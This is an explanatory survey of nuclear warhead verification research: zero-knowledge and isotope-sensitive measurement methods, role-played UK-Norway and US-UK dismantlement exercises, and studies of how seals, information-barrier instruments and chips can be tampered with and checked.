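In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies the idea to warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a row of detectors, which are gel-filled tubes where neutrons produce countable bubbles. A genuine warhead blocks more neutrons in some places than in others, so the pattern of bubbles would reveal its structure. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern.

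Suppose each detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 at one position. The host preloads that detector with 500 bubbles and sets the others the same way, so every detector holds about 1,200 after the measurement. The inspector sees a flat result, which is the same for any genuine warhead design. A fake that blocks a different number of neutrons somewhere leaves a bump or a dip.

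The host could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a reference warhead of known origin. If the host has prepared one set for each, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector will pair them as the host planned. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets, because a mismatch leaves a pattern that the inspector can see.

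The 2014 paper tested the idea only by calculation. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then built it, using an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They gave each object ten exposures of about four minutes. An object identical to the reference produced a result consistent with random noise, as it should. They also tried four fakes:

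| Change to the cubes | Chance that a genuine object would look at least this different |
|---|---|
| Pattern reversed left to right | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 in 100 |

The first three fakes were easy to catch. Whether the inspectors catch the fourth depends on the alarm threshold. If they raise an alarm at any result that a genuine warhead would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, they catch it, but they will also wrongly flag about 10 of every 200 genuine warheads. If they set the limit at 1 per cent, the fake passes. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for cases like this. Doubling the number of neutrons should make the difference much clearer, but would take another 40 minutes.

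A more serious problem, suggested by the swapped cube, is that a fake made of different materials may block almost the same number of neutrons. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, object that fast neutrons alone cannot distinguish weapons materials from well-chosen substitutes. The Princeton group had already proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies, where the differences between materials are larger. Philippe and colleagues, whose experiment used one energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, accept that tests at different energies and with real nuclear materials are still necessary.

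Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, raises a different objection in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017). He points out that inspectors are not allowed to examine the template, the preloading or the detector, so they have little reason to trust the result. The Princeton protocol partly addresses this by letting inspectors choose which detectors to use, take others home to check, and have some of them cleared and tested again after the measurement. But the host still prepares the detectors in private.

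Marleau's group built an alternative, CONFIDANTE, that needs no preloading. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector inside a rotating mask, whose two halves have opposite patterns of holes. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel and the count stays constant, so the inspector can watch the data live. In a test at Lawrence Livermore, the signals from two identical pieces of plutonium oxide cancelled, and those from two different objects did not. The team knew beforehand that the matching pair was identical, so the test showed that the device worked but did not measure how often it would catch a fake. A slight misalignment could also reveal an object's outline. Vavrek and colleagues note that the Sandia work had not shown that the method could catch a substitute neutron source of similar shape and strength.

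### Gamma rays that recognise isotopes

Danagoulian's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses nuclear resonance fluorescence. The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few precise energies and re-emit them. When a beam containing many energies passes through a warhead, each isotope in it, such as uranium-235, removes some of the gamma rays at its own energies.

The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil glows at those energies, and detectors record the glow. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker the glow. The inspector cannot easily work out that amount without knowing the foil's thickness, but can check whether two warheads produce the same glow with the same foil.

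Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. They made the fakes by replacing uranium with lead, matching the mass in the beam's path to within 1 per cent, so that an ordinary X-ray image would probably have missed the change. Three fakes with all the uranium replaced differed from the template by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6. Each object took about an hour to measure.

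An alarm set at three standard deviations catches all four. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of five for a treaty that prioritizes avoiding false alarms on genuine warheads, but that setting would let the half-lead fake pass. The false alarm rate is much less certain than the detection results because the team re-measured only one genuine object. A day later, it differed from its own template by 1.7 standard deviations, mainly because the beam had changed overnight. Such day-to-day changes would raise the false alarm rate above what random noise alone would produce.

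Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes measured in them give weaker signals, so with the MIT equipment a measurement would take hundreds or thousands of times as long for most of the designs considered. The team calculates that a dedicated facility with a far stronger beam and 30 detectors, costing about $5 million, could catch a lead substitution from a single viewing angle in 15 to 20 minutes for one uranium design and in about five hours for the hardest plutonium design.

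This method has the same trade-off between detection and secrecy that Field Test 34 measured. The inspector sees the whole encrypted spectrum and might be able to infer something about the warhead by comparing several of its peaks. The host can prevent this by adding plates of warhead material in secret amounts. The MIT team left out the plates because these would have weakened the beam and made the fakes harder to detect. The published detection figures are therefore for the less secret version of the method.

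The team did not try any geometric hoaxes either. It proposes catching them by measuring each warhead from several random angles, since a fake that matches from one side is unlikely to match from all of them. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, included this step in a related method that uses neutrons instead of gamma rays. They measure the reference and the suspect, then rotate both to the same random angle and compare them again.

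### The fakes that nobody tried

In the Princeton and MIT experiments, the people who invented the method also chose the fakes. Lead is a natural first test for an instrument that recognises uranium, but the instrument ought to detect it. Four successes out of four against such fakes do not establish the probability of detecting cheating by a host that has studied the instrument and can choose its own materials.

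The results of Field Test 34 depend just as much on the choice of fakes. Its designers meant three of the four types to fail at some level and the fourth, the Hawk, always to pass. If the Hawk passed every time, inspectors who caught 62 per cent of the fakes with X-rays must have caught about 83 per cent of the other three types. In that case, a cheating host would build only Hawks, and the inspectors would catch none of them.

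Philippe and colleagues calculate that in the zero-knowledge test, a host presenting nine fakes alongside one genuine reference would escape detection at most 19 per cent of the time. This combines a 10 per cent chance that the detectors happen to suit the objects with a 10 per cent chance of missing the fakes in the other 90 per cent of cases. The second figure is based on the assumption that for every significantly different object a host could build, some combination of angle and neutron energy would expose it nine times out of ten, and that the inspectors would pick that combination.

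Physics can rule out some fakes without anyone building them. Lead does not absorb gamma rays at uranium's energies, so no arrangement of lead alone can imitate uranium in the MIT test. A fake that passes must contain about the right amount of each measured isotope along the beam, which makes it expensive. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017), which relies on simulations, considers only hoaxes "valuable from a manufacturing standpoint". This limit is reasonable if the host wants to save plutonium, but less so if it has plenty and wants to keep its finished warheads, because even an expensive fake may then be worth making.

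A better test would use weapons materials and realistic shapes, which university physicists cannot obtain. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want American and possibly Russian weapons laboratories to assess the method. Those laboratories also employ the people best qualified to design a fake that would beat it.

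## Role-played warhead inspections

The organisers of Field Test 34 decided in advance what each team of inspectors could see. In a real inspection, two governments would have to negotiate this, and they would probably argue over details as small as individual photographs. Role-played inspections include that negotiation. One team plays the host and another plays the inspector, and they act out a visit to a weapons plant while a control team supplies the scenario. Britain has taken part in most of the well-documented exercises, first with the United States and later with Norway and others.

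### Torland and Luvania

Norway and the United Kingdom began their joint research in 2007. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), no state with nuclear weapons had tried before to work on the subject with a state that had none. One reason is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear-armed members to help others acquire the bomb, and a careless remark during an inspection might provide such help.

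The planners solved this by swapping the roles. Norway played the Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs. Britain played the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons and had accepted an invitation to monitor the dismantlement of one Odin. The Norwegian hosts had no real warhead secrets to give away, and both teams saw the problem from the other side. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium, and the planners made ordinary Norwegian facilities look like a weapons complex. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification, observed the exercise.

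A dry run in November 2008 revealed much unfinished work. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) call the dry run indispensable in *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*. The familiarisation visit followed in December, and the players stayed in role from leaving their hotel until they returned. The Luvanians toured the explosives stores, the dismantlement area and the repository, looking for weak points in the chain of custody and proposing seals or measurements to strengthen them. Torland's negotiators agreed to many things "in principle" and referred others to higher authority.

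Torland refused to let the Luvanian inspectors measure the bomb outside its container. The inspectors argued that this would show the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. They later admitted they had also wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

The monitoring visit took place in June 2009. Before entering the high-security area, the inspectors gave up their phones and watches, and inside they wrote only in numbered notepads that their escorts collected afterwards. They swept the empty dismantlement area with gamma and neutron monitors to make sure no radioactive material was already there, then sealed it. Torland brought in a container that it said held the bomb, and the information barrier showed a green light.

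Torland's staff took the bomb apart out of sight while the inspectors guarded the perimeter. The inspectors checked every person, tool and box that crossed it, except sealed containers that Torland had declared to hold the weapon or its parts. After each stage, they used the information barrier on the container said to hold the pit, the bomb's fissile core. They checked the other containers with ordinary radiation monitors and let them leave only if they were free of radioactive material. The process took several days and ended when the pit reached a monitored store.

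Torland supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell if it had swapped one for a copy. They put a blob of adhesive containing glitter on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they switched between the old and new photographs on a screen, which makes any difference easy to see. This worked well, although seals in awkward corners were difficult to photograph.

The seals had one unplanned test, when an employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a sealed door. The inspectors found the damage, and footage from the exercise's imaginary cameras then explained it. The incident shows why a second layer of monitoring is useful, but not whether a real camera would have recorded the employee.

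### What the inspectors could confirm

Luvania reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared as the Odin and its containers had gone through the declared process. The information barrier had shown a green light for "plutonium" all four times the inspectors used it. The container actually held cobalt, which the designers had set the device to recognise. These results show that inspectors could operate an information barrier during a negotiated visit, but provide little evidence of how well it would identify plutonium.

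The inspectors carefully followed the object all the way through the weapons complex but could not confirm that it was an Odin bomb, another instance of the initialisation problem. Torland showed them documents with serial numbers and dates, and let a few of them see the outer casing, but a host can forge documents and build a casing. The UK-Norway Initiative accepts that none of its measures could have confirmed what the object was.

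The planners of the 2008 and 2009 exercises told both teams that the process was collaborative. They did not include evasion or tell Torland to cheat, so the chain of custody had to withstand only accidents and mistakes.

Afterwards the participants identified several points at which Torland could have diverted material or presented a spoof. The official report plays these down, saying that Torland could not have predicted the opportunities, that they were unlikely to recur, and that a host might not risk using them. This may be true of a moment when an escort looked the wrong way, but the report also lists weaknesses that would have persisted. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal, and covers hid tools that they could neither see nor seal. A host with ten bombs to dismantle could learn a lot from the first visit, and the report says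 that, over a long period, a host with a state's resources could exploit any vulnerability in the seals.

Torland made mistakes too. Its staff were supposed to take all the measurements, but at times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have made measurements unsupervised. A Luvanian spy could have exploited this. Both teams ended the week highly confident that they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. The UK-Norway Initiative recommends developing a way to measure confidence.

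### A less helpful host

The next exercise, in December 2010, put the countries in their natural roles. Britain played the host, Torland, at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads, and Norway played Luvania. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* explains that the first exercises put little emphasis on security because the Norwegian facilities were not high-security sites. This time the planners told the host to put security first. They also told it to act as if it had little experience with inspections and to tend to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. Their published instructions don't mention cheating.

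On the first day the Norwegians asked for building plans, details of how the weapons would travel, and permission to confirm the site's position by satellite navigation. Torland refused all three. It limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing the rules on explosives and radiation. The rules were a legitimate reason, but Torland also wanted small groups because they are easier to guard.

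The 75 minutes gave the inspectors less time with the container than they expected. They had taken "the facility" to mean the room where the container stood, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing. Changing used up much of the visit. The misunderstanding was honest, but the inspectors would have had the same experience if Torland had been stalling.

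The teams also tried a random check on the seals. The inspectors picked two sets from the host's supply and took one away to test destructively. The host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag so the inspectors could watch it until the seals went onto the container. If the host had doctored a large share of the supply, the tested set would probably have included a bad seal. However, both teams lost sight of the second set at times along the way, and random sampling does not protect against a host that swaps the seals after the inspectors have chosen them.

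The Norwegians completed their assigned tasks but had low confidence in the results. They could not identify the routes by which Torland might divert material or judge how well a seal would protect a container whose construction was secret. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant 2019), a study of British verification research, reports that Norwegian participants nevertheless saw the visit as a turning point, because it convinced them that their British colleagues' security worries were genuine.

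Neither of the two Torlands had orders to cheat. The inspectors trusted the result when the host was friendly and doubted it when the host was difficult, although a host that meant to cheat would have every reason to be friendly. Some of the doubt was justified, because the difficult host had given them less evidence. The comparison is rough, because the exercises also differed in their tasks and inspectors.

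The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that a cooperative host could make inspections easier and raise confidence in the whole regime. Both are plausible, but the second is a little worrying because the teams in the 2009 exercise grew friendlier as the week went on. This also happens in real inspections, and the official report warned that inspectors need to keep their professional detachment.

### Allies with real fissile material

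Britain and the United States could make their exercises more realistic because a 1958 agreement allows them to share classified nuclear information. Their first, in May 2002, took American visitors into Burghfield, the plant where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. The visitors had instructions to learn as much as they could and to spot any errors by the hosts. According to the joint report by Britain and the National Nuclear Security Administration, minor issues at first grew into disagreement and mistrust, and the teams took time to start talking constructively.

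At Burghfield, staff who had been briefed on what was secret could answer the visitors' questions in their own words. When the Americans hosted in 2006, at the Pantex plant in Texas, they scripted their answers. The scripts protected secrets but at first made the British visitors wonder whether the people they were talking to really worked there. A third exercise, at Burghfield in 2008, tracked the dismantlement of two kinds of warhead over two weeks. It had no information barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the barrier's job by hand.

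*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the most ambitious exercise, which ran from 2010 to 2011. The United States played a country called Tachonia, and Britain played Avalonia. The two sides negotiated which instruments and seals the monitors could use, and then how they would use them. Preparations took 18 months. In November 2011 the Tachonians went to Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead, a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives.

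As in Norway, the central problem was that monitors could not watch the warhead being taken apart. The teams' answer was a "room within a room", which *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* describes as a system for maintaining the chain of custody during disassembly. Cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors at the openings formed a controlled boundary around the work. Monitors could concentrate on this boundary, which both sides had agreed on, and had less need to rely on the host's walls, which seals had peeled off in Norway.

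The two sides in the same exercise had a dispute over authentication, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They were close allies with a legal right to share nuclear secrets, so rivals could expect more serious disputes.

The quarrel also matters for detecting cheating. A monitor might reasonably suspect a host that demands to know the purpose of every check, because a cheater would want to know too. If a monitor rejects a piece of equipment without explanation, the host might reasonably suspect that the monitor is preparing a false accusation. In this exercise both suspicions arose from a misunderstanding. If honest teams behave in ways that look suspicious, inspections under a real treaty will produce false alarms. Monitors who learn to dismiss such quarrels will raise fewer false alarms, but they may also dismiss a host that is asking questions because it wants to cheat.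 Agreeing in advance on which decisions each side must explain would remove some of the ambiguity.

The joint report lists the organisers' goals for the exercise, including a full chain of custody, authentication procedures, and documents that later exercises could reuse. The list does not include testing whether the monitors would catch a dishonest Avalonia.

### Student and multinational exercises

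Between 2013 and 2015, the UK–Norway Initiative and King's College London studied the human side of verification in a series of exercises with students. According to Plant, the exercises were controlled, took place at facilities associated with a research reactor at Kjeller in Norway, and examined the questions of trust raised in 2010.

Control is valuable here because the site, the inspectors' nationality, the task and the host's manner all changed between the friendly Torland and the difficult one. Nobody can say how much of the fall in confidence came from the host's manner alone. Researchers who run similar scenarios with several groups can change one condition and keep the others fixed. Students are well suited to this because they are much easier to assemble than weapons engineers, but they have no real secrets to protect and no minister to answer to, so professionals might behave differently.

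The next large exercise, LETTERPRESS, combined the American and Norwegian strands. The United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held it over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. It simulated withdrawing warheads from deployment, a step that a treaty could include much sooner than dismantlement. The props included cases and containers from the WE177, a British bomb that left service in 1998. One senior Swedish participant said afterwards that it was the most instructive fortnight they had ever had.

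According to a statement for the four countries on Sweden Abroad, the website of Sweden's embassies, the exercise also tested ways to confirm that the host's declaration of what was on the site was complete. A chain of custody can show that a declared warhead stayed where it should, but not whether the host left other warheads undeclared. To learn how well a completeness check works, the organisers would need the host to hide something in at least some trials.

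*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multinational inspection body succeeded in the fictional scenario and that states without nuclear weapons could contribute. The partners had hoped to repeat the exercise. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) described it as one of many they planned, but two years later Plant thought a repeat unlikely because of the cost and the small British budget.

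The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2015, includes many more countries. It divides dismantlement into 14 steps, and one of its early exercises was a walkthrough of steps 6 to 10. Participants concluded that "tough challenges remain" but that existing ideas for instruments and procedures should make multinational monitoring possible.

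Germany and France then organised an exercise for the partnership, called NuDiVe, at the Jülich research centre in Germany in September 2019. Participants from 11 countries played hosts, inspectors and evaluators. The inspectors took measurements just before and just after the simulated dismantlement of a warhead, to check that the fictional state of Urania had not diverted any fissile material. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, adds in *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* that holding the exercise in a radiation laboratory made it realistic and let the participants try out procedures while the hosts removed simulated nuclear material in real time.

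In the organisers' view, NuDiVe showed that states with and without nuclear weapons can together create a disarmament process with credible verification measures. The exercise is good evidence that they can work together, but weaker evidence that the measures are credible, because NTI describes the host and inspector teams as working together to maintain the chain of custody, which a cheating host would try to break.

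### Performance or practice

In 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the country should become a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether Britain has become one or is "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament", and gives a mixed assessment.

One criticism of Britain is that it spends little on this research. Plant puts the research budget at £2–3 million a year and calls this less than 0.01 per cent of government spending on nuclear weapons. That percentage appears to be based on one year of research and ten years of weapons spending. The annual share is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent, which is still very small. Plant also points out that the programme does not seem to have involved the military unit that handles Britain's existing arms control inspections, and that no one has verified any of Britain's actual cuts to its arsenal.

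Plant argues that Britain is happy to talk about monitored dismantlement, which is very unlikely in the near term, but becomes less comfortable as the work approaches something it might have to do. The main example is the LETTERPRESS exercise. Its four partners first promised a "model verification protocol", then only "model verification strategies", and by 2019 they had published no detailed report of the exercise. Plant suspects that the vaguer wording suited Britain and the United States better, though this is an outsider's guess.

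The organisers stated modest aims from the beginning. The British–Norwegian exercises were meant to let the two countries explore the issues without spreading weapons knowledge, understand each other's problems, and discuss what a state without nuclear weapons could contribute. The planners of the 2010 exercise defined success as fully exploring how security affects an inspection, and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. The LETTERPRESS partners wanted to find out where new technology or different host procedures might help, and to gain experience in developing procedures.

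By those standards the exercises mostly succeeded. Plant's criticism is strongest when governments use that success to support a larger claim. The joint report with the National Nuclear Security Administration says that monitoring and verifying warheads is technically "feasible". The exercises support this in the sense that people can carry out the procedures in a working weapons plant, but they provide little evidence that the procedures would catch a cheat.

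Some evidence does not fit the charge that the exercises were performance. By Plant's own account, Britain did far more work with the United States than with Norway, and with far less publicity. The British and American governments did not acknowledge their collaboration until Barack Obama's second term, so they can't have earned much diplomatic credit from it before then. The British–Norwegian reports also describe the exercises' failures in some detail, including problems with the glue on the seals, which is unusual for exercises meant for show.

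### What would change if the host could cheat

Role play is good for finding problems that no single laboratory would notice. An engineer testing a seal has no reason to ask how many escorts the host can spare, or whether two teams mean the same thing by "facility". These problems affect security as well as convenience, since an inspector who runs out of time will skip checks.

The inspectors' confidence is much harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends mostly on how often they would also be confident after a dishonest dismantlement. Suppose the probability of cheating is initially 50 per cent, and inspectors report high confidence after 90 per cent of honest dismantlements. If they also do so after 60 per cent of dishonest ones, a favourable report lowers the probability of cheating only to 40 per cent. If they do so after just 5 per cent of dishonest ones, the probability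 falls to about 5 per cent. The 2009 exercise provides one favourable report on an honest host and no information about the rate for dishonest hosts.

A control team could investigate that rate by giving the host sealed instructions before each run, either to comply or to cheat by diverting the pit or substituting a fake. A cheating host could use only the time, staff and equipment that the threat model allows. The inspectors would know that cheating was possible but not whether it was happening, which would probably make them less trusting, as they should be.

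Such a series would be expensive. It would need many runs, because a handful would give only a rough estimate of the rate, and a two-week exercise with four governments is hard to arrange even once. But even a single run could have been informative. If Torland had swapped the pit in June 2009 and the inspectors had still reported high confidence, both countries would have known that their chain of custody needed repair.

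## Searching seals, instruments and chips for deliberate weaknesses

The inspectors in Torland relied on seals at every stage, and nobody in the exercise tried to defeat one. Roger Johnston led a group whose job was to try to defeat seals, the Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that a seal only has to record that someone got in, whereas a lock has to keep people out. An attacker defeats a seal by getting past it without leaving a sign that the inspector will notice.

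*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported a more thorough assessment of a larger set, and the count eventually reached 244 designs. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, these ranged from simple mechanical seals to high-tech electronic ones, and their unit cost varied by a factor of 10,000. More than half were used in critical applications, and about 19 per cent (some 46 designs) played a role in nuclear safeguards.

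The team found ways to defeat all the seals it studied, using tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. In one announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. In most of them, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. More expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar of price added less than a second to the average attack time. On that trend, a seal costing $100 more would delay an attacker by less than two minutes.

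Argonne's figures are for one person working alone with low-tech methods, which is a very modest threat model for a treaty. That person is also well practised, so the times leave out the work of inventing and rehearsing the attack. This work might deter a thief, but a state could do it once and use the method for years. However, the results are for seals alone. An attacker at a monitored site would also have to get past the cameras and the inspectors' photographs, which would take longer than four minutes.

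### Instruments that pass every test

Seals often protect the measuring instrument, which usually stays in the host's building between inspections. The host may even have supplied it. In *Vintage Verification*, a talk at a hackers' congress, Kütt and Glaser (2017) quote the manual for TRIS, the American template-matching system. According to the manual, protecting secrets is the more important requirement, so the equipment "must be provided by the host country".

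A host that supplies the instrument has a good opportunity to install a hidden switch. The instrument measures correctly until a trigger sets off the switch. The trigger could be a certain date, an odd sequence of button presses or a faint extra signal from inside the container. If the trigger is one of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, an inspector who tests a million random values has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of setting off the switch.

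Even an honest host cannot easily prove that its instrument has no hidden switch. Glaser and Kütt (2018), in a paper also called *Vintage Verification*, report that several research groups have built prototype information barriers but found it difficult to show that they contain no hidden switches or side channels (unintended routes by which secrets leak). They write that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged after almost 30 years of work.

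### Designing the instrument together

Reistad writes in *Disarmament Verification* that Britain and Norway developed their information barrier to learn how two parties can build and maintain joint confidence in equipment. The partners therefore designed the hardware and software together and planned for authentication from the start. The UK government says that starting with cobalt-60 instead of plutonium let everyone discuss the technical problems freely.

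Norway and the United Kingdom describe the later plutonium version as a light, modular, battery-powered unit built from standard commercial components. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, watched. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. An inspector can buy the same commercial components elsewhere and compare them. But neither partner designed those components, so both have to trust the manufacturers or find a way to check their work.

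The partners wrote two versions of the software to learn whether one would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a high-level language that people can read fairly easily. A compiler translates Ada into the binary code that the instrument runs, and a doctored compiler could add a hidden switch that appears nowhere in the Ada text. The other version is in assembly code, which is much closer to the binary code and so makes such a switch harder to hide this way. But assembly code is more tedious to read, so a reviewer is more likely to overlook something.

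The partners also published their algorithm, and Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) have since studied it in *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier*. Outside physicists can use the published algorithm to check whether the method would recognise weapons-grade plutonium, but they can't use it to check whether the unit in the host's building runs that method.

Joint design has another limit when only one partner has nuclear weapons. The NPT restricts the sharing of weapons knowledge, so a nuclear-armed partner that wanted to cheat would know things about the radiation from real warheads that the other partner could not take into account. It could therefore understand the weaknesses of a jointly agreed specification better than the other partner.

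Norway and the United Kingdom call their barrier a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it is elaborate and slow. They also argue that nobody can list the risks authentication must address until the inspection procedures exist, because changing a procedure can create a new opportunity to tamper. They still believe joint design can help.

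### Choosing a copy at random

The host and the inspector each want to be the last to examine the instrument, because the other side could tamper with it afterward. The host could insert a switch, or the inspector a transmitter. One solution is to build several identical copies. The host certifies them all, and then the inspector chooses at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host can let the copies chosen for dismantling leave because they have never measured a warhead.

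Suppose the host has altered k of N copies, and the inspector dismantles n of them. If the laboratory always recognises an altered copy, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if the host has altered two of ten copies and the inspector dismantles three, there are 120 possible choices of three copies. Of these, 56 include neither altered copy, so the inspector has a 53 per cent chance of catching the host.

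The host benefits from cheating only if it escapes detection and the inspector picks an altered copy for the measurement. With two altered copies, the chance of both is 56/120 × 2/7, or about 13 per cent.

| Altered copies out of ten | Chance that dismantling three exposes the host | Chance that the inspector unknowingly uses an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
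| 5 | 92% | 6% |

The host does best by altering two copies, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of exposure. Few governments would like those odds. A host that alters just one copy has a 1 in 10 chance of success, because the inspector chooses at random which copy goes beside the container. That chance falls only if the inspector has more copies to choose from. Dismantling more copies raises the host's risk of exposure but does not make it less likely to succeed.

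The arithmetic fails if the host can swap the chosen copy before the measurement. Preventing a swap takes either continuous observation or a good seal. The Norwegians did not manage continuous observation when they sampled seals in 2010, and Johnston's results on seals are not encouraging. The arithmetic also fails if the laboratory cannot recognise the alteration, because a host with an undetectable switch would put it in all ten copies and succeed every time.

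### Open and vintage electronics

Simpler instruments give the laboratory less to examine. The processor board in TRIS has a chip with about 4 million transistors, and Kütt and Glaser object that outsiders cannot inspect the design of most of the hardware. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes an alternative that Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser built, the Information Barrier Experimental. It uses a single-board computer called the Red Pitaya and as few other components as possible. Its designers offer it as a cheap platform on which different groups can test and compare ideas, and do not suggest using it on real warheads.

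Open designs let many people look for weaknesses, but the inspector still has to show that the unit matches the published design. For a modern processor, this means checking millions of transistors far too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

Glaser and Kütt therefore chose the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer of the 1980s, to analyse signals from a standard radiation detector. It can detect subtle differences between two radiation signatures in two or three minutes, so the processor is fast enough. The processor's age is an advantage because nobody making home computers at the time had a reason to build in a way to deceive warhead inspectors.

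That argument applies only to chips that have been out of the host's hands since they left the factory. Otherwise, the host could put a modern chip in a vintage casing. Inspectors who opened a sample of the chips would have a good chance of noticing, because the features of a real 6502 are large enough to see under an optical microscope. The detector and the board that connects it to the computer are newer and would need separate checks.

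*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes, as its title suggests, that different suppliers provide the hardware and the firmware (the software stored inside the device), so that neither controls the whole instrument. This makes cheating harder but does not rule it out, because the hardware supplier could add a circuit that overrides the firmware.

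At some point, somebody has to compare a physical chip with a reference. The design file that the factory received is a better reference than a chip believed to be clean, provided that the design itself contains no deliberate weaknesses. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that a buyer who distrusts the factory cannot safely assume a reference chip is clean, because the same factory made it.

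### Comparing chips with their designs

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well this comparison reveals hardware trojans. They assumed that the design was clean but the factory or shipper was dishonest. They used four chips from successively finer manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Together the chips contained 3,410,580 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip.

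Nobody can alter a finished chip in this way, so the red team altered the design files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips and had them manufactured, made small changes to the files without telling the blue team, the defenders, where. In each file, he added four cells and replaced six. In total, the 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of all cells.

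The blue team ground away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the design file and cut out a picture of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias in places where the design had only filler cells, which compute nothing. Vias are vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots in the images. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with another cell of the type the design specified for that position.

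| Generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 unaltered cells. Even this low rate creates a lot of work on a chip with over a million cells. On the 28 nm chip, a person would have to examine all 367 cells the software flagged, only 7 of which were real changes. Dirt caused some of the errors, since a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on a chip this small.

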